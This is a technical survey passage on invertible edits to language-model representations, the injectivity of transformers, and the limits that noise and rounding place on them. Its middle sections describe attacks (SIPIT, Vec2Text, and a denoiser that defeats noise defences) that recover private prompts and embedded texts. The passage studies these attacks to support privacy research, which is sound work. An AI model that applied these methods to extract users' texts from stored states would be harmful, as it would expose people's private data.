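Several recent rotation methods also depend on where a vector starts. SphericalSteer, also in *Steering Geometry*, rotates a vector only if it is closer, by a sufficient margin, to the opposite of the desired direction than to the desired direction itself. A vector it rotates can therefore land on one it leaves unchanged. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) makes the target depend on the absolute value of the cosine between the vector and the steering direction. Under the simpler of its two rotation methods, vectors with cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 that are otherwise alike have the same target, so they become identical.

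### Why an invertible edit can still change behaviour

Training fitted the weights of a model's later layers to the original vectors, and those weights stay fixed after the edit. If F is everything the model computes after the point of the edit, the output is F(h) before the edit and F(T(h)) afterwards. To recover the old output, the later layers would first have to apply T⁻¹, which their fixed weights don't do.

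In the two-class example, suppose steering adds 4 to the component along v. The means move from −2 and +2 to 2 and 6. A later layer that still uses zero as its threshold puts almost everything in the upper class and is correct about 51% of the time. A probe with its threshold at 4 is correct 97.7% of the time.

At a language model's last layer, one can calculate how the edit affects the model's choice of words. Fixed output weights turn the final vector into a score for every token, and the simplest decoding rule picks the highest-scoring token. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo prove that subtracting a share s of the component along v changes the scores by a fixed pattern over the vocabulary, with the size of the change set by s times the cosine between h and v. The final normalisation also rescales all the scores by the same positive factor, which doesn't affect their order. Using this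 formula with s = 1, Dang and Ngo correctly predicted the edited model's first token on 96.1% of prompts.

For example, suppose a model's final vector is (3, 2), where the first number is token A's score and the second is token B's. The model picks A. Halving the first number gives (1.5, 2), so the model picks B. Doubling the first number would recover the original vector, but the model's output weights don't do this doubling.

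Steering can also give the later layers vectors that they would never otherwise receive. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under standard assumptions about how a model is built and trained, a steered vector almost surely matches no vector that any prompt produces. Prompts reach only separate points in the space, and a shift almost never moves one exactly onto another. A prompt might still make the model give the same answer, because different internal states can produce the same text. An observer who knows the steering vector can also still subtract it.

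Many-to-one edits, by contrast, may leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged. Sharma and colleagues found directions in a model's representations from which a probe could partly predict how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Projecting out two of these directions left the model's accuracy unchanged to three decimal places, while projecting out two random directions lowered it by about 20 percentage points on average.

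## Networks that keep their whole input, and attacks that recover it

An edit can remove only what a representation holds, so it matters how much of the input a network keeps. Some networks provably keep all of it, and attackers have recovered entire texts from language models' vectors. Many steps in a network, such as ReLU, map different points to the same one, and researchers long assumed that these steps discard much of the input.

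### An image classifier with invertible layers

An image classifier must give the same label to many different pictures, such as photographs of a dog from different sides and in different light. A common explanation is that classifiers learn to do this by discarding irrelevant variation layer by layer. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) tests whether this loss is necessary, using a classifier whose layers cannot lose information.

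Each block of the network splits the representation into two halves, x and y, and computes

x′ = S(y)

y′ = x + F(y)

F is a small network of convolutions and ReLUs, and S either leaves its input alone or rearranges it. To run the block backwards, one computes

y = S⁻¹(x′)

x = y′ − F(y)

As in a coupling layer, F does not need an inverse. If S leaves y unchanged and F is a ReLU, the block turns x = 5 and y = 2 into (2, 7), and x = 5 and y = −2 into (−2, 5). In both cases the first output is y, and subtracting ReLU(y) from the second gives x = 5.

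Classifiers also usually shrink the picture's grid between layers, often by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. This can turn different pictures into the same result, so Jacobsen and colleagues replaced it. Their version of S moves the four values of each 2×2 patch into four separate channels, which makes the grid smaller without discarding any values.

They trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared them with a ResNet, a standard classifier. The error is the share of photographs whose top-scoring class is wrong.

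| Network | Error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
| i-RevNet, wider version | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, smaller version | 26.7% | 29 million |

The wider version matched the ResNet but needed seven times as many parameters. The smaller version, similar in size to the ResNet, was two percentage points worse, though Jacobsen and colleagues think more tuning could reduce the gap. When they ran this smaller version backwards from its last invertible layer, it reproduced ImageNet pictures with an average relative error of three parts in a million, close to the computer's rounding error.

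A good classifier therefore does not have to discard information before its final step. That step averages the representation over the picture and computes 1,000 scores, so different pictures can produce the same scores. The earlier layers shrink variation that does not help with the task and make the classes easier to separate. On a subset of 100 classes, a simple classifier worked almost as well when it used only the 200 or so directions in which the final representation varied most. The representation still contained the rest of the information about the picture, but much of it was in very small variations.

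### Why different prompts give different states

Unlike Jacobsen and colleagues' network, language models are not designed to be invertible. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's mean from each of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so it turns both (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Even so, Nikolaou and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different states at the last token.

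The theorem applies to prompts, not to every vector in the space. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts. Layer normalisation merges two of them only if their vectors happen to differ in exactly the way it removes, and the theorem rules out such coincidences.

The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the model's weights, θ, as the variable. Write r(s;θ) for the last-token state. The squared distance

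D(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

is zero exactly when the two prompts collide, meaning that they produce the same state. The argument then has four steps.

1. D is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. The model combines sums, products, exponentials, smooth activation functions and divisions by numbers that are never zero. All of these are real-analytic, and so is any combination of them. (ReLU has a corner at zero, so the proof does not cover models that use it.)
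2. D is not zero everywhere. To show this, one choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough. If the prompts differ at the last position, the weights can simply pass that token's own vector through to the end. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token's information to the last position.
3. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, and a dart that lands at random on the plane has probability zero of hitting a line with no thickness. Developers draw a model's initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, so the probability of a collision is zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets without volume still have no volume when combined.
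4. Gradient descent preserves this property. Each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Except on a set of weights with no volume, this map is locally invertible. It can stretch or bend a region of weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume onto the thin set where collisions occur. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

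Many unlearning methods also change the weights by gradient steps, so similar reasoning may apply to them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a small modification of the proof to show that a model's next-token probabilities, like its hidden states, almost surely identify the prompt.

Setting the weights by hand can still create a collision. If two words have exactly the same embedding (the vector that represents a word at the model's first layer), swapping one for the other never changes any state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) points out a more common departure from the theorem's assumptions. Computers store weights as rounded numbers, which form a finite grid with no volume. Training may also clip the weights or gradients, which can flatten a region of possible weights to zero volume. The theorem therefore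 describes an idealised model. It also gives no minimum distance between states, so two of them could differ by less than a computer can register.

### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested real models for collisions using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code. In several models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, they computed each prompt's last-token state and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

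Two randomly chosen texts usually have little in common, so this is a fairly easy test. For a harder test, the researchers took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, and again none collided. These searches cover a tiny fraction of all prompts, but they include many pairs that differ in a single token, where collisions seem most likely.

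Rounding the weights did not produce collisions either. When Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models at 8 and at 4 bits per number, the smallest distances between last-layer states grew. But a model with rounded weights still computes its states at higher precision, so this did not test the effect of rounding the states themselves.

### Recovering prompts from hidden states

Even if only one prompt can produce a given state, an attacker has to find it. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. SIPIT, an algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues introduce in the same paper, avoids this search by using the states at every position in one layer. In these models, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore run the model on possible first tokens until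 one reproduces the first state, then keep that token and repeat the process for each later position. For 20 tokens, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million.

SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which token to try next. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Most were meaningful sentences, and a tenth were random tokens. SIPIT recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt.

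SIPIT can recover a prompt even when the states contain small errors. At each position, it finds the right token as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, SIPIT still recovered every 10-token prompt they tried, after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

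If a company rotates every state before storing it, an attacker who knows the rotation can either undo it and run SIPIT as usual, or apply the same rotation to each candidate's state and compare the result with the stored one. The second approach doesn't require an inverse, so it works with any known edit that keeps the candidates' states distinct.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower attack that gives more information about which tokens are hard to recover. At each position, they replace the token's embedding with an arbitrary vector and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's state matches the target. They then test whether any of the real tokens with the nearest embeddings reproduces the state. On 10-token web texts and GPT-2 Small, the attack recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when it tested up to 2,000 nearby tokens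 per position, and 97.5% with more gradient steps and up to 10,000 nearby tokens. On 100 prompts given to both attacks, SIPIT recovered all of them and was 47 times as fast as this more thorough version.

Most of the errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie in a crowded region, where a slight inaccuracy leads to the wrong neighbour. The attack recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably because their embeddings are farther from their neighbours, and these are often the more sensitive parts of a text. An attacker can also tell when the attack has failed, because a correct token reproduces the target state almost perfectly and a wrong one leaves an error many orders of magnitude larger.

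Both attacks need the state at every position. The theorem still guarantees that the last state alone identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the text from it to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a decoder to do this on 500,000 pairs of GPT-2 states and the texts that produced them. Given a single state, the decoder predicted 7.8% of tokens correctly and never recovered a whole text. A similar decoder given the states at all 32 positions recovered 94% of texts exactly. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the single state also identified the text, and the decoder failed to extract it. A probe that fails on such a state likewise does not show that the information is missing.

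### Recovering text from embeddings

Search engines and similar systems often represent a whole text as one vector, called an embedding. Companies keep large databases of embeddings, sometimes assuming that nobody can turn them back into text. The theorem about hidden states does not settle whether that assumption is correct, because it covers only the last-token state of one type of transformer. Some embedding models have a different design, and a commercial provider may not disclose how its model works.

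*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that text can often be recovered from its embedding in practice. The paper's method, Vec2Text, uses a trained model to guess the text from its embedding. It then embeds the guess, and a second model revises the guess based on the difference between the two embeddings. Vec2Text repeats the embedding and revision until the two embeddings are close. The attacker must be able to submit texts to the embedding model, but doesn't need to see its weights. In the best setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

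Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on two commercial embedding models and on GTR-base, an older open model. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind. The table shows how often the reconstruction matched the original exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
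|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

These rates are well below 92%, but the two tests are hard to compare. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of revision, kept only one guess at each round, and tested on kinds of text not used in training. The health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because many follow a set pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. A reconstruction with one wrong word also counts as a failure here. For all three models, the reconstructions of ordinary prose were close to the originals by a measure of similarity in meaning. Short pieces of computer code were much harder to recover.

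### Noise as a defence

A common defence is to add a small random number to each coordinate of an embedding before releasing it. If the noise is small, searches still return nearly the same results, but Vec2Text reconstructs the text much less accurately. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, measured this effect on GTR-base's 768-coordinate embeddings, using Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. They scored the reconstructions by BLEU, which measures how much their word sequences overlap with those of the original text, from 0 to 1.

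| Attack | Embeddings | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | No noise | 0.63 |
| Vec2Text, trained without noise | Noisy | 0.13 |
| Vec2Text, trained with noise | Noisy | 0.19 |
| Vec2Text with a denoiser | Noisy | 0.49 |

Training Vec2Text on noisy embeddings helped only a little, partly because of how it revises its guesses. The provider adds fresh noise whenever the attacker embeds a guess, so the difference between the guess and the target contains noise from both embeddings. This combined noise has a typical length of √2 × 0.01 × √768, or about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one embedding. As the guess improves, the true difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the attack starts revising its guesses in response to the noise.

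The denoiser is a small network that estimates the original embedding from the noisy one. Embeddings of real texts occupy only a small part of the embedding space. Random noise mostly pushes an embedding out of that part, so the denoiser can learn to push it back. Wang and colleagues trained it on noisy embeddings alone, using a formula that estimates the denoiser's error from the known amount of noise. When they later doubled the noise without retraining, the BLEU score was still 0.40. The noise had therefore destroyed much less information than the drop from 0.63 to 0.13 suggested.

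More noise can defeat an attack, but it can also make the model's predictions worse. Bell added Gaussian noise to GPT-2's hidden states and retrained the 32-position decoder for each kind of noise. With the same amount of noise in every coordinate, the decoder still got 95.3% of tokens right and recovered 22.6% of whole texts, close to the 21% expected if errors at the 32 positions were independent. When Bell instead added more noise to the coordinates that affect the model's predictions least, and less to the others, the decoder's token accuracy fell to 1.1% and it recovered no whole texts.

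But strong noise also damages the model's own predictions. Bell tested 1,536 combinations of layer, noise type and noise strength across five models. The attacker had to pick the right text from at least 50,000 candidates. No combination both kept the model's top prediction unchanged at least half the time and limited the attacker's success rate to half or less.

### How many prompts fit in one state

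Limited precision also puts a limit on how many prompts a single state can tell apart. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token's state as 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one state takes up

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

so there are at most 2^65,536 different states. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and specifying one of them takes log₂ 128,256, or about 16.97 bits. The number of prompts with n tokens is therefore about 2^(16.97n), which is larger than the number of states when

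n > 65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,862

Some prompts longer than this must share a last-token state, because there are more such prompts than possible states. Llama 3.1 8B accepts prompts more than thirty times this length. These shared states do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that states consist of exact real numbers.

Almost all of the prompts in this count are random strings of tokens. Real text is more predictable, so there are far fewer realistic prompts of a given length. If real text took 3 bits per token, for example, collisions would be unavoidable only beyond about 21,800 tokens. The limit also applies only to a single state. Someone who has the states at every position gets another 65,536 bits for each token, far more than the 17 bits needed to specify it.

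A model may not use all the room it has, so collisions could also begin earlier than the count requires. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, apply similar reasoning to a model's outputs. Suppose that a prompt consists of m vectors of d numbers, that the vectors lie within a distance r of zero, and that the model cannot distinguish values closer than ε. The model can then produce at most

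(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. To test such limits, they looked for prompt vectors that would make a model reproduce a given text. With Pythia 1B, a small open model, each extra vector allowed about 137 more tokens, while Meyer and colleagues calculated theoretical limits about five to eight times as high.

Von Strauss looked for collisions after rounding the states themselves, a step known as activation quantization. He ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts made from 100,000 film reviews and web texts and saved the last-token states at each layer. He then rounded every number to one of a set of evenly spaced levels that covered the layer's whole range of values. He found no collisions without this extra rounding or at 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of different prompts had identical states, mostly in the deeper layers.

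These collisions happened because the rounding levels were far apart compared with the differences between states, not because there were too few possible states. Even at 4 bits per number, there are 2^16,384 possible states, far more than the number of prompts. If the values in a layer run from −150 to 150, 4-bit rounding in this scheme uses steps of 20, and every number between −10 and 10 becomes 0. A single extreme value widens the steps, so it can erase small differences in all the other coordinates. Von Strauss notes that setting the range separately for each coordinate, or ignoring extreme values, could reduce the distortion.

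He also derives a condition under which rounding is safe. With steps of size δ, rounding moves each number by at most δ/2, and so moves a vector of d numbers by at most √d × δ/2. If the two closest states are a distance m apart, they cannot meet as long as each moves by less than m/2. Rounding therefore causes no collisions if

δ < m/√d

For 4,096 numbers, √d is 64, so steps smaller than 1/64 of the smallest distance between states prevent collisions even in the worst case. Larger steps do not necessarily cause a collision.

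When rounding does give two prompts the same state, an observer of that state can no longer tell which prompt the model received. As with other merges, the observer may still learn a concept that the prompts share.

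## How noise and rounding destroy what an invertible map preserves

An invertible edit preserves information, but noise or rounding applied afterward can destroy some of it. How much is lost depends on the edit. If the edit shrinks the difference between two classes, noise that was previously harmless can hide the remaining difference.

### Noise after an invertible map

In the earlier example, the two classes' components along v have means of −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. Partial ablation with α = 0.9 shrinks this component tenfold, but without noise the best accuracy stays at 97.7%. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 after the edit raises each class's standard deviation from 0.1 to √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1.005. The class means are still only 0.2 from zero, so the best accuracy falls to 57.9%. Without the edit, the same noise would reduce it only to 92.1%.

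| α | Class means | Standard deviation with noise | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 and +4 | 2.24 | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| 0 | −2 and +2 | 1.41 | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | −1 and +1 | 1.12 | 97.7% | 81.4% |
| 0.9 | −0.2 and +0.2 | 1.00 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| 0.99 | −0.02 and +0.02 | 1.00 | 97.7% | 50.8% |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

With noise, accuracy declines gradually as α approaches 1 instead of dropping suddenly. At α = −1 the edit doubles the component, so the noise obscures it less.

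An observer can still undo the edit by multiplying by ten, but this also multiplies the noise. For any invertible linear map T and noise N,

T⁻¹(T(X) + N) = X + T⁻¹(N)

Shrinking the component tenfold and then adding noise of standard deviation 1 has the same effect as adding noise of standard deviation 10 to the original component. If the noise comes first, however, accuracy is 92.1% for every α except 1, because the edit preserves whatever information remains after the noise. Rotation doesn't increase the information lost to noise if the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, since rotating such noise leaves its distribution unchanged.

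When the concept is also Gaussian, a simple formula gives the remaining information in bits. Suppose that A has variance S and that an observer sees A plus independent noise of variance N. The observed number has variance S + N, or N once A is known. Subtracting the two differential entropies gives

I = ½ log₂(2πe(S + N)) − ½ log₂(2πeN) = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. In the earlier example about an author's age, the signal and noise variances were both 1, which gives half a bit. Multiplying the noisy value by c and then adding fresh noise of variance 1 gives a signal variance of c² and a total noise variance of c² + 1. This leaves 0.496 bits for c = 10, 0.29 bits for c = 1, and only 0.007 bits for c = 0.1.

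The formula gives zero only when the signal is zero. Gaussian noise after an invertible map can therefore make a concept very hard to read, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of removal. An observer may also be able to reduce the noise by averaging. If a system adds fresh noise each time it releases the same vector, averaging 100 copies cuts the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. In the example with α = 0.9, this raises accuracy from 57.9% to 92.1%. An observer who knows the noise exactly, perhaps from the random number generator's seed, can subtract it and lose nothing.

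### Fixed-point and floating-point rounding

Rounding the same number always gives the same result, so averaging repeated readings does not recover the lost information. How much information rounding destroys depends on how the computer stores numbers.

A fixed-point format can store only evenly spaced numbers, such as whole numbers. Rounded to whole numbers, the original component still predicts the class 96.3% of the time. After partial ablation with α = 0.9, almost every value rounds to 0, and accuracy falls to 50.1%.

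Neural networks usually use floating-point formats, which, like scientific notation, store a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. The gaps between representable numbers are therefore smaller near zero. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4% of its size, whether the number is 2 or 0.2. Shrinking a number therefore loses almost no relative precision until underflow, when the number is too small for the format's range of exponents. In bfloat16, numbers smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ start to lose precision, and still smaller numbers become zero.

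The loss happens when the computer adds a small number to a large one. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so the format can store 100 + 2 and 100 − 2 exactly. If the 2s are first scaled down to 0.2, both results round to 100 and can no longer be told apart.

This can happen in real representations because a concept's direction rarely lines up with one coordinate. Its component is usually spread over many coordinates that also carry other information. But that other information can keep rounding from erasing some of the small differences. If it changes a coordinate's value from 100 to 100.15, adding 0.2 gives 100.35, which rounds to 100.5, while subtracting 0.2 gives 99.95, which rounds to 100.

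When the coordinates vary over many rounding steps, rounding errors behave roughly like independent noise whose standard deviation is the step size divided by √12. For a step size of 0.5, this is about 0.14. If every coordinate had this step size, the error along v would also be about 0.14, because v has length 1. A probe that combined all the coordinates would then still be right about 87% of the time at α = 0.9.

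### Running training backwards

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) ran into this problem in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* when they tried to reverse a network's training. They wanted to calculate how settings such as the learning rate affected the trained network's error. This calculation needs the weights from every training step, which take up too much memory to store, so they planned to recompute them by working backwards from the final weights.

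They used gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a velocity v for each weight w. If g is the gradient and η the learning rate, each step computes

v ← γv − (1 − γ)g

w ← w + ηv

The decay factor γ is slightly less than 1. To reverse a step, one subtracts ηv from w, recomputes g, adds (1 − γ)g to v, and divides the result by γ. In exact arithmetic, this recovers the previous weights and velocity.

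Maclaurin and colleagues write that the method "fails utterly" on a computer, because multiplying by γ in fixed-point arithmetic discards the last digits of the velocity. Each backward step multiplies the resulting error by 1/γ, so with γ = 0.9, a hundred backward steps magnify it about 38,000 times.

Their solution was to store the lost digits separately. For γ = ¾, starting with 0 in the separate store, their procedure gives these results:

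| Velocity before | Velocity after | Separate store |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 13 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 11 | 0 |
| 15 | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying whole numbers by ¾ and rounding leaves three possible results for every four inputs, so two of the inputs share a result. The separate store holds extra information to distinguish them. Multiplying by γ adds an average of log₂(1/γ) bits to this store. For γ = 0.98, that is 0.029 bits, about a thousandth of the size of a new 32-bit number.

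Maclaurin and colleagues note that floating-point arithmetic only moves the loss from the decay step to the addition that follows, as in the example of 100 + 0.2. Setting γ to 1 would avoid the loss, but training would no longer converge. Ideally, training takes every starting point to the same optimum, so it is a many-to-one map.

### Recurrent networks that cannot forget

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. At each step, many such networks multiply every number in the state by a factor z between 0 and 1, then add new information. *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks* (MacKay, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) presents networks in which this step is invertible in exact arithmetic. In fixed-point arithmetic, however, multiplying a number by ½ discards its last bit.

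They first tried leaving out the multiplication, so that the state lost nothing. To show why this fails, they considered a network that must repeat each token one step after reading it. An ordinary network can do this with a small state because it can forget each token after repeating it. In a perfectly reversible network, the final state determines every earlier state, and each of those identifies a token, so the final state must contain the whole sequence. A state of ten 32-bit numbers holds 320 bits, enough for at most 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32.

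In experiments, small versions of these networks could not learn the task. They also predicted words in newspaper text less well than even simple recurrent networks.

MacKay and colleagues then restored the multiplication and stored the lost bits separately, using the method from Maclaurin's paper. When each number could lose up to three bits per step, one reversible network had a perplexity of 72.8 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 73.0 for its ordinary counterpart, and used about a tenth of the memory for its states. Limiting the loss to one bit per step worsened another design's perplexity by four or five points. The networks needed to remove information from their states to work well, but that information could still be recovered using the stored bits.

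Transformers keep a separate vector for each token, so they don't have to fit a whole sequence into one fixed-size state. Reversible versions, built to save memory during training, can still accumulate rounding errors from layer to layer. Zhang, Lewis and Kleijn (2024), in *On Exact Bit-level Reversible Transformers Without Changing Architectures*, found that errors accumulated when they reversed a 12-block version of GPT-2. They made the reversal exact by rounding the states to a fixed grid and storing one extra bit per number per block.

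*Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (Gal, Eliasof et al., 2025) explains why a network is hard to reverse when its layers shrink patterns in the state. If each layer multiplies a pattern by r, the reverse pass multiplies it by 1/r. With r = 0.9, fifty layers shrink the pattern to about 0.5% of its size, and reversing them magnifies errors in it 194 times. In the paper's simplified linear analysis, a network is stable in both directions only if |r| = 1. The paper's GPT-2-sized reversible models performed about as well as ordinary ones.

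Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, used a similar design to train a 120-billion-parameter model on a single eight-GPU machine. He had to turn off dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, because the reverse pass could not reproduce the random choices and would have reconstructed the wrong states.

### Inverses that magnify errors

Mathematicians use bi-Lipschitz constants to describe how sensitive a map and its inverse are to small errors. As *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) defines them, they are positive numbers L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of points x and y,

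L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖

The map multiplies the distance between any two points by at least L₁ and at most L₂. Its inverse can therefore magnify an error by at most 1/L₁. Partial ablation with α = 0.9 has L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1, so undoing it can magnify errors tenfold.

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, use these constants to limit the error when a computer applies a map and then its inverse. If the forward computation adds an error δ and the inverse adds δ₂, the recovered input is wrong by at most

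‖δ‖/L₁ + ‖δ₂‖

An exploding inverse is one that can magnify errors without limit. This cannot happen if the forward map has a positive L₁, a lower bound on the factor by which it scales the distance between two inputs. Coupling layers that only shift half of the vector have a positive L₁, provided the function that computes the shift is Lipschitz. Layers that also scale that half may not, because the scale can come arbitrarily close to zero.

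Their simplest example repeatedly multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Each repetition makes the gap between two starting numbers ten times smaller. After nine repetitions, numbers that were 1 apart are 10⁻⁹ apart. By then, both are close to 0.137, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer may store the same number for both. If the computer only multiplied by 0.1, the numbers would stay distinct for much longer.

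Behrmann and colleagues also trained invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10. The smallest stretch factor in the table is the smallest singular value they measured. This is the factor by which the network scales a small change in the direction it shrinks most.

| Coupling layers | Accuracy | Smallest stretch factor | Error in recovered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 89.73% | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| Scale and shift | 89.07% | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | Infinite |
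| Scale and shift, with a penalty for instability | 89.47% | 0.096 | 0.00096 |

The classifiers were almost equally accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal that one of them could not be inverted in practice. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) cites this problem and presents networks whose design guarantees a limit on how much the inverse magnifies errors.

An inverse can also work on inputs like the model's training data and fail on others. Behrmann and colleagues tested Glow, an invertible image model, after training it on CIFAR-10. It recovered CIFAR-10 pictures with very small errors, but the error was infinite for 37% of pictures of textures and for every picture of random noise.

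A failed reconstruction does not prove that the output has lost a particular concept. In *Embracing the chaos*, Xu and Campbell (2023) compared ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with 2,048-bit arithmetic on long chains of invertible maps. In two test problems, rounding errors grew as large as the spread of the data in fewer than 100 steps, and the computed inverse did not return to the starting point. Even so, the chains often produced accurate samples and probability densities. Xu and Campbell explain that a rounded path can stay close to an exact path from a slightly different starting point, so individual points may be wrong while the overall distribution is nearly right. Rounding may also make it impossible to recover a representation exactly but still leave enough information to identify the author's gender.

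### Comparing class separation with noise

To estimate how well noise protects a concept, one can compare the separation between the classes after the edit with the noise that any reader must face. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread, the best accuracy is

Φ(D / 2s)

D is the distance between the class means, s is the standard deviation with noise included, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Without the edit, D/s = 4/1.41, so Φ(D/(2s)) is 92.1%. After the edit with α = 0.9, D/s = 0.4/1.005, so Φ(D/(2s)) is 57.9%.

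This comparison has to cover the whole representation. Suppose 100 components carry information about the class, each with the same separation and with independent variation and noise. Combining them makes D/s ten times as large. Even with α = 0.9 and added noise, a probe that uses all 100 would be right 97.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a probe that uses only one.

For a guarantee about individual states, the smallest distance between states matters more than the average. Von Strauss's condition for safe rounding requires errors to stay below half the smallest distance. Von Strauss also proves that no higher limit would be safe, because errors of half that distance can move the two closest states to the midpoint between them. To preserve a concept, only states with different values of it have to stay apart.

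Some users can avoid noise or rounding that affects others. If a company adds secret noise to a vector and releases only the result, everyone who receives the vector gets the noise too. But if the company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model with more precise arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, for example, 100 + 0.2 and 100 − 0.2 remain different numbers. So a developer who relies on partial ablation and 16-bit rounding hides the concept only from people who keep the 16-bit setting.

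## Information that an observer cannot use

An observer may have every digit of an edited vector and still be unable to learn a concept from it. The observer may lack computing power or labelled examples. Mutual information doesn't depend on either, so researchers have proposed other measures that do. The observer may also not know which edit produced the vector. Unlike the other two limits, this one can affect mutual information, because a secret edit can reduce it to zero.

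### What a probe measures

Researchers often probe a language model to find out how much grammar its representations contain. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if "how much" means mutual information, researchers know the answer before they train a probe.

The argument concerns BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a sequence of vectors, one for each token. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces exactly the same vector twice for different sentences or positions. They consider a coincidence vanishingly unlikely, because one can list all sentences but not all the points in a continuous space. (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* later proved a similar property for transformers that generate text.) BERT is then a bijection, a one-to-one correspondence, between sentences and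 their sequences of vectors. Let S be the sentence, and let A be a grammatical property, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in it. Applying the data-processing inequality twice, as before, gives

I(A;BERT(S)) = I(A;S)

BERT's vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well a sentence determines its own grammar, which is a property of language, not of BERT. A perfect probe of an untrained network with random weights would give the same result if that network also mapped different sentences to different vectors.

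On this view, researchers should also choose their probes differently. Many prefer simple ones, for fear that a complex probe will learn the task by itself. But suppose a probe assigns probability q(A|Z) to the correct label, and let L be its average log loss, E[−log₂ q(A|Z)]. This loss can't be lower than the true uncertainty H(A|Z), so

I(A;Z) ≥ H(A) − L

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

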